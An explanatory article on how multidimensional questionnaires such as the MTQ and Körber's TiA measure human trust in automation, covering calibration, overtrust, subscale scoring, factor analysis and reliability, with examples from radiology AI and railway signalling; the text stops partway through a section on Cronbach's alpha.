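# Measuring trust in automated systems with multidimensional questionnaires: what the subscales capture and what they cannot show

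## What a trust questionnaire tries to measure

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements about an automated system, such as "The system is reliable". Psychologists and engineers use these questionnaires to learn how pilots, drivers, doctors and plant operators regard the machines and software that support their work. Many questionnaires group the statements into subscales, each covering one aspect of the system. The Multidimensional Trust Questionnaire (MTQ) of Roesler, Rieger and Manzey (2022) has subscales for performance, utility, purpose and transparency. The scores are based on what people report. The system's quality and how people use it need separate measurements, although people use the word "trust" for all three in everyday speech and in a fair amount of research.

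*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the differences. In this study, 20 Dutch radiologists looked for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on seven CT scans each. They first read each scan without the AI and recorded the nodules, the probability of cancer and advice on follow-up. They then saw the AI's reading, which marked the nodules it had detected, labelled each as benign or malignant, and gave a confidence level. After seeing it, they could change their first assessment. Separately from these decisions, the researchers measured how much each radiologist trusted the AI before a tutorial on it, after the tutorial, and after the last scan.

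Trustworthiness, in this case, consists of the properties of the AI that would justify trust. The AI marked at least one real nodule on every scan and at least one false nodule on four of the seven scans. The probability that a label was correct was only 0.25 to 0.38 for malignant labels and 0.94 or more for benign labels.

Perceived trustworthiness is the radiologist's judgement of such properties, and that judgement can be quite inaccurate. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) describes a simulated X-ray task in which people received advice from a human or a technical assistant and later estimated its reliability. Their estimates averaged about 77%, although the advice had been right in 90% or 100% of cases.

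Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. In the study by Ewals and colleagues, radiologists changed the number of reported nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. An unchanged assessment does not prove distrust, since the AI may have agreed with the radiologist. Trust scores fell significantly among the radiologists whose AI gave reasons for its labels, but there was no significant difference in changed assessments between this group and the radiologists who saw labels without reasons. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in behaviour.

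People's attitudes to a system probably will not always match their behaviour. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. In *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), two of the 18 radiologists interviewed said they would not use even a very accurate AI if it slowed them down much. People under time pressure may also follow a system they do not particularly trust.

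### Overtrust, calibration and appropriate reliance

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability on a graph, where calibrated trust falls on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. As an example of overtrust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

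A questionnaire can record trust and perceived trustworthiness without anyone examining the system, because both are states of one person. Overtrust and calibration are relations between a person and a system, so an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 might be overtrust towards one AI and reasonable towards another. If a software update makes the AI worse, a radiologist can begin to overtrust it without changing their opinion of it.

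Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Both depend on what the person does and whether the output in that case is correct, so good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a radiologist rightly believes that a benign label is correct 97 times in 100 and accepts every such label. The radiologist's trust is well calibrated, but three in every hundred accepted labels are wrong.

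Lee and See also describe two finer properties of calibration. Resolution is how sharply trust rises and falls with capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. The lung AI deserves far more trust when it labels a nodule benign than when it labels one malignant, but a radiologist who knows this can give only one answer to the item "The system is reliable".

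Whether trust in a system is warranted depends partly on the standards of the person using it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish a system's characteristics, which are the same for everyone, from its actual trustworthiness, the degree to which those characteristics meet a given person's standards. A novice who does better with the system than without it might reasonably accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might need 95%. In another example, two people want an AI that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. The AI reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets the standard for one of them but not the other. Anyone who calls a person's trust excessive therefore has to specify the task and the standard.

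Questionnaire ratings also use different units from measures of system performance. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, define overtrust as perceived capability above actual capability. Percentages allow a direct comparison, as in the X-ray task, where 77% can be compared with 90% or 100%. Agreement ratings from 1 to 5 do not, because nobody can say what accuracy a 4 corresponds to.

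### Where the dimensions come from

The usual dimensions of trust in automation have close relatives in research on trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wanted to separate trust from its causes and its results. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which places it nearer to an intention than the attitude of Lee and See. Actually taking the risk is a further step. From more than twenty earlier works, some of which listed as many as ten grounds for trusting someone, they kept three:

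- ability, the skills that let a person have influence in some particular domain;
- integrity, keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable;
- benevolence, wanting to do good to the other person, apart from any profit in it.

Their argument for keeping the grounds separate uses the example of an employee considering a mentor. The mentor may know the profession thoroughly and have a spotless reputation, but the employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake because the mentor has no particular attachment to them. A kind mentor who does not understand the company could damage the employee's career despite good intentions. The basic case for subscales is that one overall rating would not show which ground was missing.

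Lee and See name performance, process and purpose as the grounds for trust in automation, terms that Lee and Moray had used in 1992. Lee and See match these to the grounds in Mayer's model and in about a dozen other works on trust.

| Ground for trusting a person | Ground for trusting automation | What a radiologist might ask about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often are its labels correct? |
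| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it judge nodules by features that matter medically? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its makers developed it, and whether it serves the user | Did they build it for scans like these, and in the patient's interest? |

Ability and performance correspond closely. The other pairs fit less well, because Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and a nodule detector has no principles or wishes. Lee and See address this by including the designers' intentions. In their account, users tend to credit a system with a good purpose if someone has told them what its designers intended. But their account of purpose combines two ideas, that people are using the system for the job its designers had in mind and that the system is well disposed towards the user. The difference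 matters when writing questionnaire items. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point to a scale whose purpose items are about whether the makers designed the system for a specific task. A system built with bad intentions could score well on these items.

Researchers also define the dimensions differently, so the name of a subscale is a poor guide to its contents. One earlier model of trust among managers included reliability, which Mayer and colleagues place under integrity and Lee and See place under performance. Lee and See also include predictability in performance, but a later questionnaire by Körber, as Fröhlich and colleagues describe it, groups predictability with understandability under process.

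Lee and See also expect users to infer one dimension from another. Someone who sees good results may infer that the method is sound, and someone who knows the designers' aims may infer how the system probably works. A radiologist with no information about the algorithm can therefore still rate it, but the rating may largely reflect an impression of the results.

Practitioners mention similar grounds for trust. Of the 18 radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed, 17 named accuracy and reliability, 16 the institution behind the AI, and nine transparency. The interview guide already contained questions on system and developer factors, which weakens this support. It is more telling that all 18 said they cared about the time the AI would save them. Neither list of three has an obvious place for time savings, but the MTQ has a utility subscale, which covers how useful the system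 is to the person.

Some philosophers argue that trust requires a partner capable of goodwill or commitment, so people can at most rely on a machine, not trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat AI systems as things to trust is a separate, empirical question. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is enough for a questionnaire, which records only the person's side of the relationship.

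### A general tendency and trust in one system

People also differ in how readily they trust in general. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity to trust, and treat it as a stable trait that matters most before a person knows anything about the other party. Separate questionnaires measure the propensity to trust technology. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) develops one with data from 669 people. It distinguishes among this general tendency, the perceived trustworthiness of a particular system, and the intention to rely on that system in a specific situation. The tendency to trust technology overlaps only partly with the tendency to trust people. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England and weaker ones in Germany and Singapore.

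When people answer a trust questionnaire affects what it measures. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants rated their trust from 0 to 5 before seeing any of the AI's feedback, after each examination they read with it, and again at the end. Students' average rating was 4.1 before, 3.5 during and 3.4 at the end, while qualified radiographers' was 3.9, 3.0 and 3.2. The first ratings cannot reflect experience with this AI, so they must come from a general tendency to trust, reputation and hearsay. Some of the later drop may be due to missing ratings, since only 44 of the 54 students and 34 of the 40 radiographers gave a final one.

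A strong general tendency to trust is not the same as overtrust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system in front of them, but say this needs more research. Some questionnaires nevertheless combine statements about a person's general tendency to trust with statements about a particular system. Körber's includes "I rather trust a system than I mistrust it" alongside statements about the particular system, so averaging all the answers mixes a trait of the person with their judgement of the system.

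### Items, subscales and composite scores

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from answers, and any single answer is only a rough sign. One radiologist may take "reliable" to mean accurate, another may take it to mean that the software does not crash, and a third may tick the wrong box. Averaging several items on the same subject partly cancels out such errors. If each answer equals the person's attitude plus a random error of variance σ², and the errors are independent, the average of *k* answers has an error variance of σ²/*k*, so four items cut it to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the items share, such as those caused by a habit of agreeing with every statement.

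A rating item is one statement with a numbered scale for the answer. A subscale is a group of items that researchers average into one score for one dimension, and a composite score is a single number for the whole questionnaire. Suppose a radiologist rates an AI 4, 5 and 3 on three performance items, and 2 and 2 on two purpose items. The performance score is 4 and the purpose score is 2. The composite is 3.2 if the researchers average all five items, and 3 if they average the two subscales. The radiologist thinks the AI works well but has doubts about whose interests it serves, and either composite would look like a lukewarm opinion.

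Most items in such subscales ask about the system rather than about trust itself. "The system is reliable" expresses a belief about the system, which is perceived trustworthiness, whereas "I trust the system" expresses the attitude of trust. Everett and colleagues note that many scales mix the two. They doubt that the two can, or even should, be cleanly separated, because thinking well of what a system can do is often part of what people mean by trusting it. They add that even ratings of an AI's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust in it. A high performance score is therefore good evidence of what a person believes about the system, but somewhat weaker evidence that the person trusts it.

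## The four subscales of the Multidimensional Trust Questionnaire

The MTQ began as a German questionnaire that Rebecca Wiczorek proposed in 2011. Roesler and colleagues translated and adapted it, and tested their version in two studies in 2022. It has 16 items, which people answer on a four-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) gives an example of a transparency item: "The way the system works is clear to me." The German and English versions are both on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials.

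The answer scale has no midpoint, so someone with no idea how a system works still has to lean towards agreement or disagreement. Their score then looks the same as that of someone with a mild opinion.

The MTQ's items build on Lee and See's three grounds for trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance and purpose each have their own subscale. The transparency subscale covers part of process, and the utility subscale is an addition.

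### What the items cover and what people need to know

The performance items cover how well and how reliably the system does its task. To answer them from experience, people must have seen the system's output and learned whether it was right. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), an experiment with 80 students, shows how much this depends on the set-up. The students used the lengths of bars on a screen to sort simulated products into intact and faulty ones, while an automated aid recommended "pass" or "sort out". During 80 training trials with the aid, all of them learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could also work out how often the aid was right. During the 200 main trials, only half got this feedback. The other half could compare the aid's advice with their own impression of the bars,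 but that impression was often wrong as well.

The utility items ask how useful the system is to the person. To judge this, people need to know their own work, what they would do without the system, and how much time and effort it takes to use. Lee and See have no matching dimension because their grounds for trust all describe the automation, whereas usefulness also depends on the user's situation. An accurate AI is of little use to a radiologist who already sees everything it marks, and a mediocre aid can be very useful to someone with too much to do. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to an unreliable automatic controller once faults made the plant too hard to run by hand.

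Utility resembles "perceived usefulness" in the Technology Acceptance Model, the best-known theory of why people take up new tools at work. The model explains adoption largely by people's beliefs that a tool will help with the job and that it will be easy to use. Charles (2014) extended the model to railway signalling and applied it to the Train Graph, an electronic tool already in use on one part of the railway. Experience and prior knowledge were vital when signallers judged whether the tool was relevant to their job and would bring them an advantage. A novice and an expert could therefore give the same system quite different utility scores without either being wrong.

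It is debatable whether utility belongs in a trust questionnaire. People can find a system useful without trusting it much, as when a driver follows a navigation app but checks every turn against the road signs. But trust in Lee and See's sense includes an expectation that the system will help with the person's goal, and a system that doesn't help cannot meet that expectation, however well it works. Keeping utility as a separate subscale is a reasonable compromise, since anyone who considers it related to trust but not part of it can leave it out of the analysis.

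The purpose items, which match purpose in Lee and See, are about the intentions behind the system and whether it is meant to serve the user. People seldom learn much about intentions by using a system, so they rely on hearsay, reputation or inference from the results. Ratings of purpose can nevertheless differ from ratings of performance. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, a pilot study that used Körber's questionnaire, reports average ratings of 4.40 out of 5 for the developers' intentions and 3.62 for the system's performance.

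The transparency items measure how clear the system's workings seem to the person. They correspond only partly to process in Lee and See, because process also includes whether the system's methods suit the situation. A signaller may see exactly how a program ranks late trains and still think the ranking foolish. These items are also unusually easy to answer without the relevant knowledge, since a person needs only an impression to say that the workings seem clear.

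Several things can make a system seem transparent. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compares two AI tools that suggest settings for a design. One explained its suggestions in words, and the other let designers mark regions of the design space as forbidden and watch the search proceed. The researchers expected the explanations to raise scores on the MTQ's transparency subscale, but found no significant difference. One participant said of the tool without verbal explanations, "I can see the big picture". Others found some of the explanations too generic or too long.

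### The two studies of 2022

Roesler and colleagues first tested whether the answers of 160 participants followed the four proposed dimensions. Factor analysis, which the next section explains, confirmed that they did. If people who rated a system's performance highly had always rated its purpose and transparency equally highly, the four subscales of the MTQ would have measured a single general opinion.

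*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* reports a similar separation of performance, process and purpose into distinct factors in a different scale, which Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 to fit Lee and See's theory. The division therefore probably does not depend on the wording of the MTQ. That scale does not measure utility, however, and the evidence that people distinguish utility from performance comes from the MTQ study. Neither result shows whether people's beliefs about a system are correct, because everyone in a sample could be wrong about how a system works and their answers would still form a transparency factor.

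In the second study, an experiment with 181 participants, Roesler and colleagues varied whether support came from a human or a decision support system (software that gives advice), and whether participants experienced one failure or none. Support from a human mainly affected scores on the performance subscale.

This result is surprising because a human colleague has intentions and a computer program has none, which suggests that the two should differ most on the purpose subscale. Perhaps the participants assumed that both had good intentions. People who volunteer for an experiment have little reason to think that an adviser, human or automated, is working against them. The purpose ratings could differ more in a bank or a hospital, where an adviser may have commercial interests.

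The performance subscale may also measure something broader than an estimate of how often the advice is right. In a loan-decision experiment from the same series as the X-ray task, the same three researchers found that people trusted a human expert (average rating about 85 out of 100) more than an AI (about 76) or a decision support system (about 78), but the kind of adviser made no significant difference to ratings of reliability. If having a human adviser changes performance scores but not reliability ratings, the subscale's extra items probably measure a general impression of competence. However, the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so this is only one possible reading.

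### What a single trust item reflects

Many researchers skip the subscales and ask one question. Roesler asked "How much do you trust the robot?" and had people answer from 0 to 100. A single item takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it during a task without interrupting the work for long. A single item also makes some comparisons simpler. Wiczorek had proposed the original multidimensional questionnaire, but Wiczorek and Meyer used a single trust item in the experiment on faulty products. They wanted to compare people's trust in the aid with their self-confidence, which they also measured with one item.

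A single item is enough for some purposes. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compares one item with two established questionnaires in a scenario about COVID-19 triage. The single item detected clear breaks in trust about as well as the longer questionnaires.

Roesler and colleagues found, however, that a single trust item correlated mostly with the performance and utility subscales. People who thought the support worked well and was useful tended to say they trusted it, while their views on its purpose and transparency were less related to their answer. This pattern has at least two plausible explanations, which lead to different expectations about other settings.

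One possible explanation is that people take "trust" in a machine to mean that it works and that it helps. If so, a single question about trust would lean towards performance and utility in almost any setting.

The other explanation is that people base their answers on what they learned during the task. Participants in an experiment see advice, and sometimes a failure, but learn little about who built the system or how it works. Their purpose and transparency ratings may then be partly guesses, and guesses correlate weakly with other measures. Correlations are also weak if nearly everyone gives the same answer, because a subscale on which people hardly differ cannot account for differences in their trust. If this explanation is right, a single item would reflect other dimensions among people who have used a system for years and differ in how well they think they understand it.

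Under either explanation, a high answer to the single item is weak evidence that people find a system transparent or well intended. Such an item can also miss differences that the subscales detect. In Roesler's later experiment with an industrial robot, groups differed in their transparency and purpose ratings but not in their answers to the single trust item. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions against a related shortcut, which is to ask only about a system's reliability or accuracy and treat the answers as a measure of trust. Those questions leave out the other dimensions, whereas people answering a single trust item can at least take them into account.

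### Trust among railway signallers

An older survey gives some idea of what is associated with trust among experienced users. Balfe and colleagues studied signallers in four British signalling centres who worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets train routes according to the timetable and determines which train goes first when some are late. The signallers monitor ARS and can set a route themselves or switch it off for a stretch of track. All 21 signallers in the survey had at least five years' experience with it.

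In Balfe (2010), *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. The signaller then rated 19 statements on a five-point scale. Eighteen covered dimensions such as reliability, competence, understandability, predictability and faith, and the last was "I trust ARS". The survey predates the MTQ of 2022, but several statements resemble its items on performance or transparency. A table gives the average rating for each statement and shows whether the signallers who intervened least agreed or disagreed significantly more than those who intervened most.

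| Statement | Closest MTQ subscale | Average (1 to 5) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ARS performs well under normal running conditions" | Performance | 4.57 | No |
| "ARS performs well under disturbed conditions" | Performance | 1.67 | No |
| "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to" | Performance | 3.33 | Yes |
| "I understand how ARS works" | Transparency | 4.10 | Yes |
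| "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" | Transparency | 3.10 | Yes |
| "ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions" | Transparency | 3.05 | Yes |
| "I trust ARS" | None (overall trust) | 2.90 | Yes |

Signallers who intervened little had more trust in ARS than those who intervened a lot. They also felt they understood it better, found it more predictable, relied on it more to function as it should, and had more faith that it would cope with unfamiliar situations. The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, more than reliability or competence, distinguished the two groups.

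That result is hard to compare with the MTQ finding, though it seems to contradict it. Roesler and colleagues correlated a single trust item with the subscales, whereas Balfe and colleagues compared two groups of signallers, so their survey shows only that understanding and overall trust were both higher in the same group. The survey also had no statements about the designers' intentions or directly about whether ARS was useful, so it does not test purpose or utility.

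The groups were also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Testing 19 statements at a 5% threshold would likely produce about one significant difference by chance, and Balfe and colleagues found seven. Chance would not usually produce that many, but answers to similar statements are correlated, so the seven results are not independent evidence. The lack of a difference in competence is less informative, because a comparison of such small groups can easily miss a real difference.

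Balfe suggests that signallers may largely agree about the competence of ARS but differ in how well they can understand and predict it. This fits the explanation that trust varies with whatever users differ on, but the spread of the answers only partly supports it. The standard deviation (how far answers spread around the average) was 0.51 for performance under normal conditions, but 1.02 for performance under disturbed conditions and 1.10 for whether ARS signals trains as competently as a signaller. The three statements about understanding had standard deviations between 1.00 and 1.09. Signallers therefore disagreed about competence in disruption about as much as about their own understanding.

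The consequences of an error may also affect the ratings. ARS runs on top of the interlocking, a safety system that stops it from making dangerous mistakes and that the signallers trust very much. Balfe interprets their low trust in ARS as mostly a matter of efficiency. A wrong decision by ARS usually means late trains, and the signallers' ratings might have been different if it had meant a collision.

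The survey also illustrates two problems with rating items, both of which apply to the MTQ. Six signallers disagreed that ARS would always make the same decision in the same circumstances, although it follows fixed rules and does. Balfe points out that the questionnaire measured perceived understanding, and that actual understanding may be lower. The other problem, as with the lung AI, is that one statement can cover very different situations. Signallers rated ARS near the top of the scale for normal running and near the bottom for disruption, and when Balfe asked whether they could count on it to do its job, most chose the neutral answer. The MTQ's four-point scale would have made them choose a positive or negative answer.

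### Scoring the subscales

To score the MTQ, researchers average the answers to the items in each subscale. With 1 for "disagree" and 4 for "agree", scores run from 1 to 4, and 2.5 is the middle of the range. Suppose a signaller has these averages:

- performance 3.0
- utility 3.5
- purpose 3.0
- transparency 1.5

If each subscale counts equally, the composite score is (3.0 + 3.5 + 3.0 + 1.5) / 4 = 2.75. This is slightly above the middle and suggests mild trust, but it does not show that the signaller finds the system's workings very unclear.

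A colleague who scores 1.5 for performance, 3.0 for utility, 3.0 for purpose and 3.5 for transparency also averages 2.75. Better explanations might help the signaller who finds the system unclear, but they would do little for the colleague, who understands the system well enough and thinks it does its job badly.

A single trust item would probably separate these two people. If their answers depended mainly on performance and utility, the signaller, who averages 3.25 on those subscales, would report more trust than the colleague, who averages 2.25. But the signaller's answer would still not reveal the low transparency score. The composite and the single item both reduce trust to one number, but the researcher sets the weights in the composite, while each respondent to the single item weighs the dimensions without saying how.

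Composites also make some effects harder to detect. Suppose a new display raises transparency scores by an amount δ and leaves the other subscales alone. The composite rises by only δ/4. Random variation shrinks as well when researchers average four subscales, but usually by less. If every subscale has standard deviation σ and each pair of subscales has correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the composite is

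σ√(1 + 3*r*) / 2.

If the subscales correlate at 0.5, the effect in standard deviations is about a third as large on the composite as on the transparency subscale. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if detecting the change in transparency takes 50 people per group, detecting it in the composite would take about 500. If the display had instead raised all four subscales by δ, about 31 people per group would be enough to detect the change in the composite.

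## How subscales are built and tested

Averaging several answers into a subscale score makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers check this by looking at which answers correlate, but they do so late in the process of developing a questionnaire. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, divide this process into 18 steps, from defining what the questionnaire should measure to writing its manual. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to correct later, since analyzing the answers can't make up for a topic that no item covers.

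Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), published in 2019, is a useful example because its development included most, but not all, of these steps.

### Writing and choosing the items

Körber defined trust in automation as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. Three of the TiA's six subscales correspond to Lee and See's grounds for trust. The reliability and competence subscale corresponds to performance, the understandability and predictability subscale to process, and the subscale on developers' intentions to purpose. A fourth covers overall trust in the system. The last two are about the person, and in Körber's model they affect how strongly the other judgements influence trust.

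| TiA subscale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | 6 | "The system works reliably" |
| Understandability and predictability | 4 | "The system state was always clear to me" |
| Intention of developers | 2 | "The developers take my well-being seriously" |
| Trust in automation | 2 | "I trust the system" |
| Familiarity | 2 | "I have already used similar systems" |
| Propensity to trust | 3 | "Automated systems generally work well" |

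Stefana and colleagues recommend writing three or four times as many items as the final questionnaire needs. Körber wrote 57 and tested them in an online study. An item that almost everyone answers in the same way does little to tell people apart, so Körber looked at the average and spread of the answers. Körber also considered how closely each item correlated with the rest of its subscale and whether it repeated the content of another item. Dropping 40 items left 17. Körber also merged two subscales and later added two more items.

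Selecting items by such statistics can narrow a subscale. An item about rare but serious failures may correlate only weakly with items about everyday performance. A researcher who drops it for that reason gets a more consistent subscale that leaves out something important. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* argues that test developers put too much weight on consistency among items and often report little evidence of anything else.

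Expert review is meant to ensure that a scale's items cover the topic. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, started from the same theory by Lee and See and wrote 21 items, seven each for performance, process and purpose. Nine reviewers from psychology, human factors and user research rated how well each item suited its dimension. After their comments, Cui and colleagues removed an item on dependability and added one on integrity, which Lee and See place under process. Four master's students then marked any wording they found unclear.

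Experts may not notice how ordinary users read an item. Stefana and colleagues therefore also recommend interviewing five to fifteen future respondents, who put each item into their own words or think aloud while they answer. These interviews can reveal that people understand a word like "reliable" in different ways.

### Loadings, cross-loadings and correlated factors

Once enough people have answered, researchers use factor analysis to find out whether the items form the intended groups. A factor is the statistical counterpart of a dimension. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives the basic model, in which each answer has two parts:

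answer = loading × dimension + error.

If the answers to an item and the dimension are both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the item's loading is the correlation between them. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the dimension accounts for. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loading of 0.79 on competence for the item "The AI is reliable", so competence accounts for about 62% of the variation in answers to that item. An item on how quickly the AI works had a loading of 0.57, so competence accounts for only about 32%. Many people evidently consider an AI fast but not especially competent, or competent but not especially fast.

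Researchers cannot observe a dimension directly, so they have to infer the loadings from the correlations between answers. In the model, the correlation between two items on the same dimension is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Factor analysis starts with all the correlations in the data and estimates the loadings that best reproduce them.

An item has a cross-loading if it has a sizeable loading on a second dimension as well as its own. Cui and colleagues dropped three such items after their first survey, including "I can rely on the xxx system for my purposes of use", where "xxx" stands for the system's name. This item probably loaded on two dimensions because people may rely on a system either when it works well or when they believe it was made to help them. A subscale score that includes such an item partly measures the other dimension.

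Dimensions can also correlate with each other. If performance and purpose correlate highly, people who think a system works well usually also think it is well intended. The correlation between two items on different dimensions is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the dimensions. In the example above, if the dimensions correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the items falls from 0.56 to 0.28, which is easy to see in the data. If the dimensions correlate at 0.95, it falls only to 0.53. The items then correlate almost as strongly as if they were on the same dimension, so researchers have little reason to keep two subscales.

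*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale based on Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, more strongly than either did, on average, with its own items, so the researchers treated them as one dimension. A general measure of how well the statistical model fit the data was 0.957 with three dimensions and 0.955 with two, so it could not have settled whether benevolence and integrity were distinct.

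Other researchers have kept dimensions that were nearly as close. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), affective trust, which is more emotional, and cognitive trust, which is more reasoned, correlated at 0.94. The researchers kept both because they related differently to other psychological measures. That is a sensible reason, since two attitudes can go together in one sample and still have different causes. But the individual scores become hard to interpret. If two subscales each have a reliability of ρ (the share of the variation in scores that is not random error) and their dimensions correlate at φ, the reliability of the difference between the two scores is

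ρ(1 − φ) / (1 − ρφ).

When two subscales each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.94, the gap between people's two scores has a reliability of 0.19, so about four fifths of the variation in that gap is error. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between competence and a dimension that combines benevolence and integrity. With that correlation, the reliability of the gap rises to 0.58, which is enough to compare groups but still rough for judging one person.

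### Exploring the factors and confirming them

Researchers normally run two kinds of factor analysis. In an exploratory analysis, they let every item load on every factor and look for the number of factors and the grouping of items that best fit the answers. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify in advance which items belong to which factor, usually set all other loadings to zero, and test how well the model reproduces the correlations between the items. Stefana and colleagues list common standards for a good fit, such as a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of at most 0.06, but warn that no cut-off suits every model.

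The confirmatory analysis should use answers from new people. An exploratory analysis fits the chance patterns in one set of answers along with the real ones, so a second test on the same answers is almost bound to succeed. Sun and colleagues used answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to reduce 72 items to 22, which formed four factors. They then tested this grouping on another 1,426 people and obtained a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055.

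Körber did only the exploratory half. After selecting the items, Körber gave them to a second online sample and concluded that the answers gave preliminary support to the proposed factors, though some revisions might be necessary. George Mason University's HRI Scale Database rates questionnaires for research on robots and automation. Its entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* lists the lack of a second test of the factors as one of the TiA's gaps and the number of participants as another. The database's standard is at least ten people per initial item, or 570 for Körber's 57. (The MTQ study, with 160 people and 16 items, just reaches that ratio.) The entry also notes that the two extra TiA items were added after the analysis, so the database's ratings do not cover them.

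The TiA meets 8 of the database's 13 criteria (62%). One criterion it fails is that the final items should capture the definition. The database gives no reasons, but none of the 19 items is about whether people would be willing to make themselves vulnerable to the system. The closest is probably "I can rely on the system".

These gaps make the TiA's own development study weak evidence for exactly these six subscales, but they do not show that the subscales are wrong. Anyone with a few hundred completed questionnaires could provide stronger evidence.

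Cui and colleagues did run a confirmatory analysis, but their results raise other doubts. They first asked 326 people with no experience of highly automated driving to rate such a system. Performance and process items formed a single factor, and most purpose items formed another. A second survey, of 300 people, gave the same two factors for a less advanced driving system that most of them had never used. But when the same 300 people rated the navigation on their phones, which nearly all of them had used, three factors appeared.

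The second factor in the first survey was very weak. A factor's eigenvalue measures its strength, and an eigenvalue of 1 equals the variation in a single item. Cui and colleagues kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and their two had eigenvalues of 9.81 and 1.03. Stefana and colleagues recommend parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those from random data. Random answers from 326 people to 18 items would typically give a second eigenvalue of about 1.3, so parallel analysis would probably have left only one factor. However, much the same items formed the second factor again when people rated a different driving system, which is evidence in its favour.

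For the confirmatory analysis, the same 300 people rated four other products, including robot vacuum cleaners and payment by facial recognition. The fit was good for products they had not used (CFI 0.958, RMSEA 0.053) and slightly below the usual standards for products they had used (0.943 and 0.076). The factors are therefore not specific to driving and navigation, but they may not appear among other people, because anyone with an unusual way of answering would have answered that way for every product.

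The names of the three factors also don't fully match their items. In the navigation survey, the item on understanding the system's design principles fell under the purpose factor. The process factor consisted of two items on whether the system suits the user's purposes and one on using it within its limits. A researcher would therefore learn little from that process score about whether people understand how a system works.

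### Reliability

A reliable subscale gives scores with little random error. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, and its standardized form needs only the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

The formula follows from the factor equation. Suppose all items have the same loading, so that *r* is the loading squared. When *k* answers are added up, the dimension contributes a variance of *k*²*r*, because its part is the same in each answer. The errors are independent and partly cancel out, so they contribute only *k*(1 − *r*). Alpha is the first variance divided by the sum of the two.

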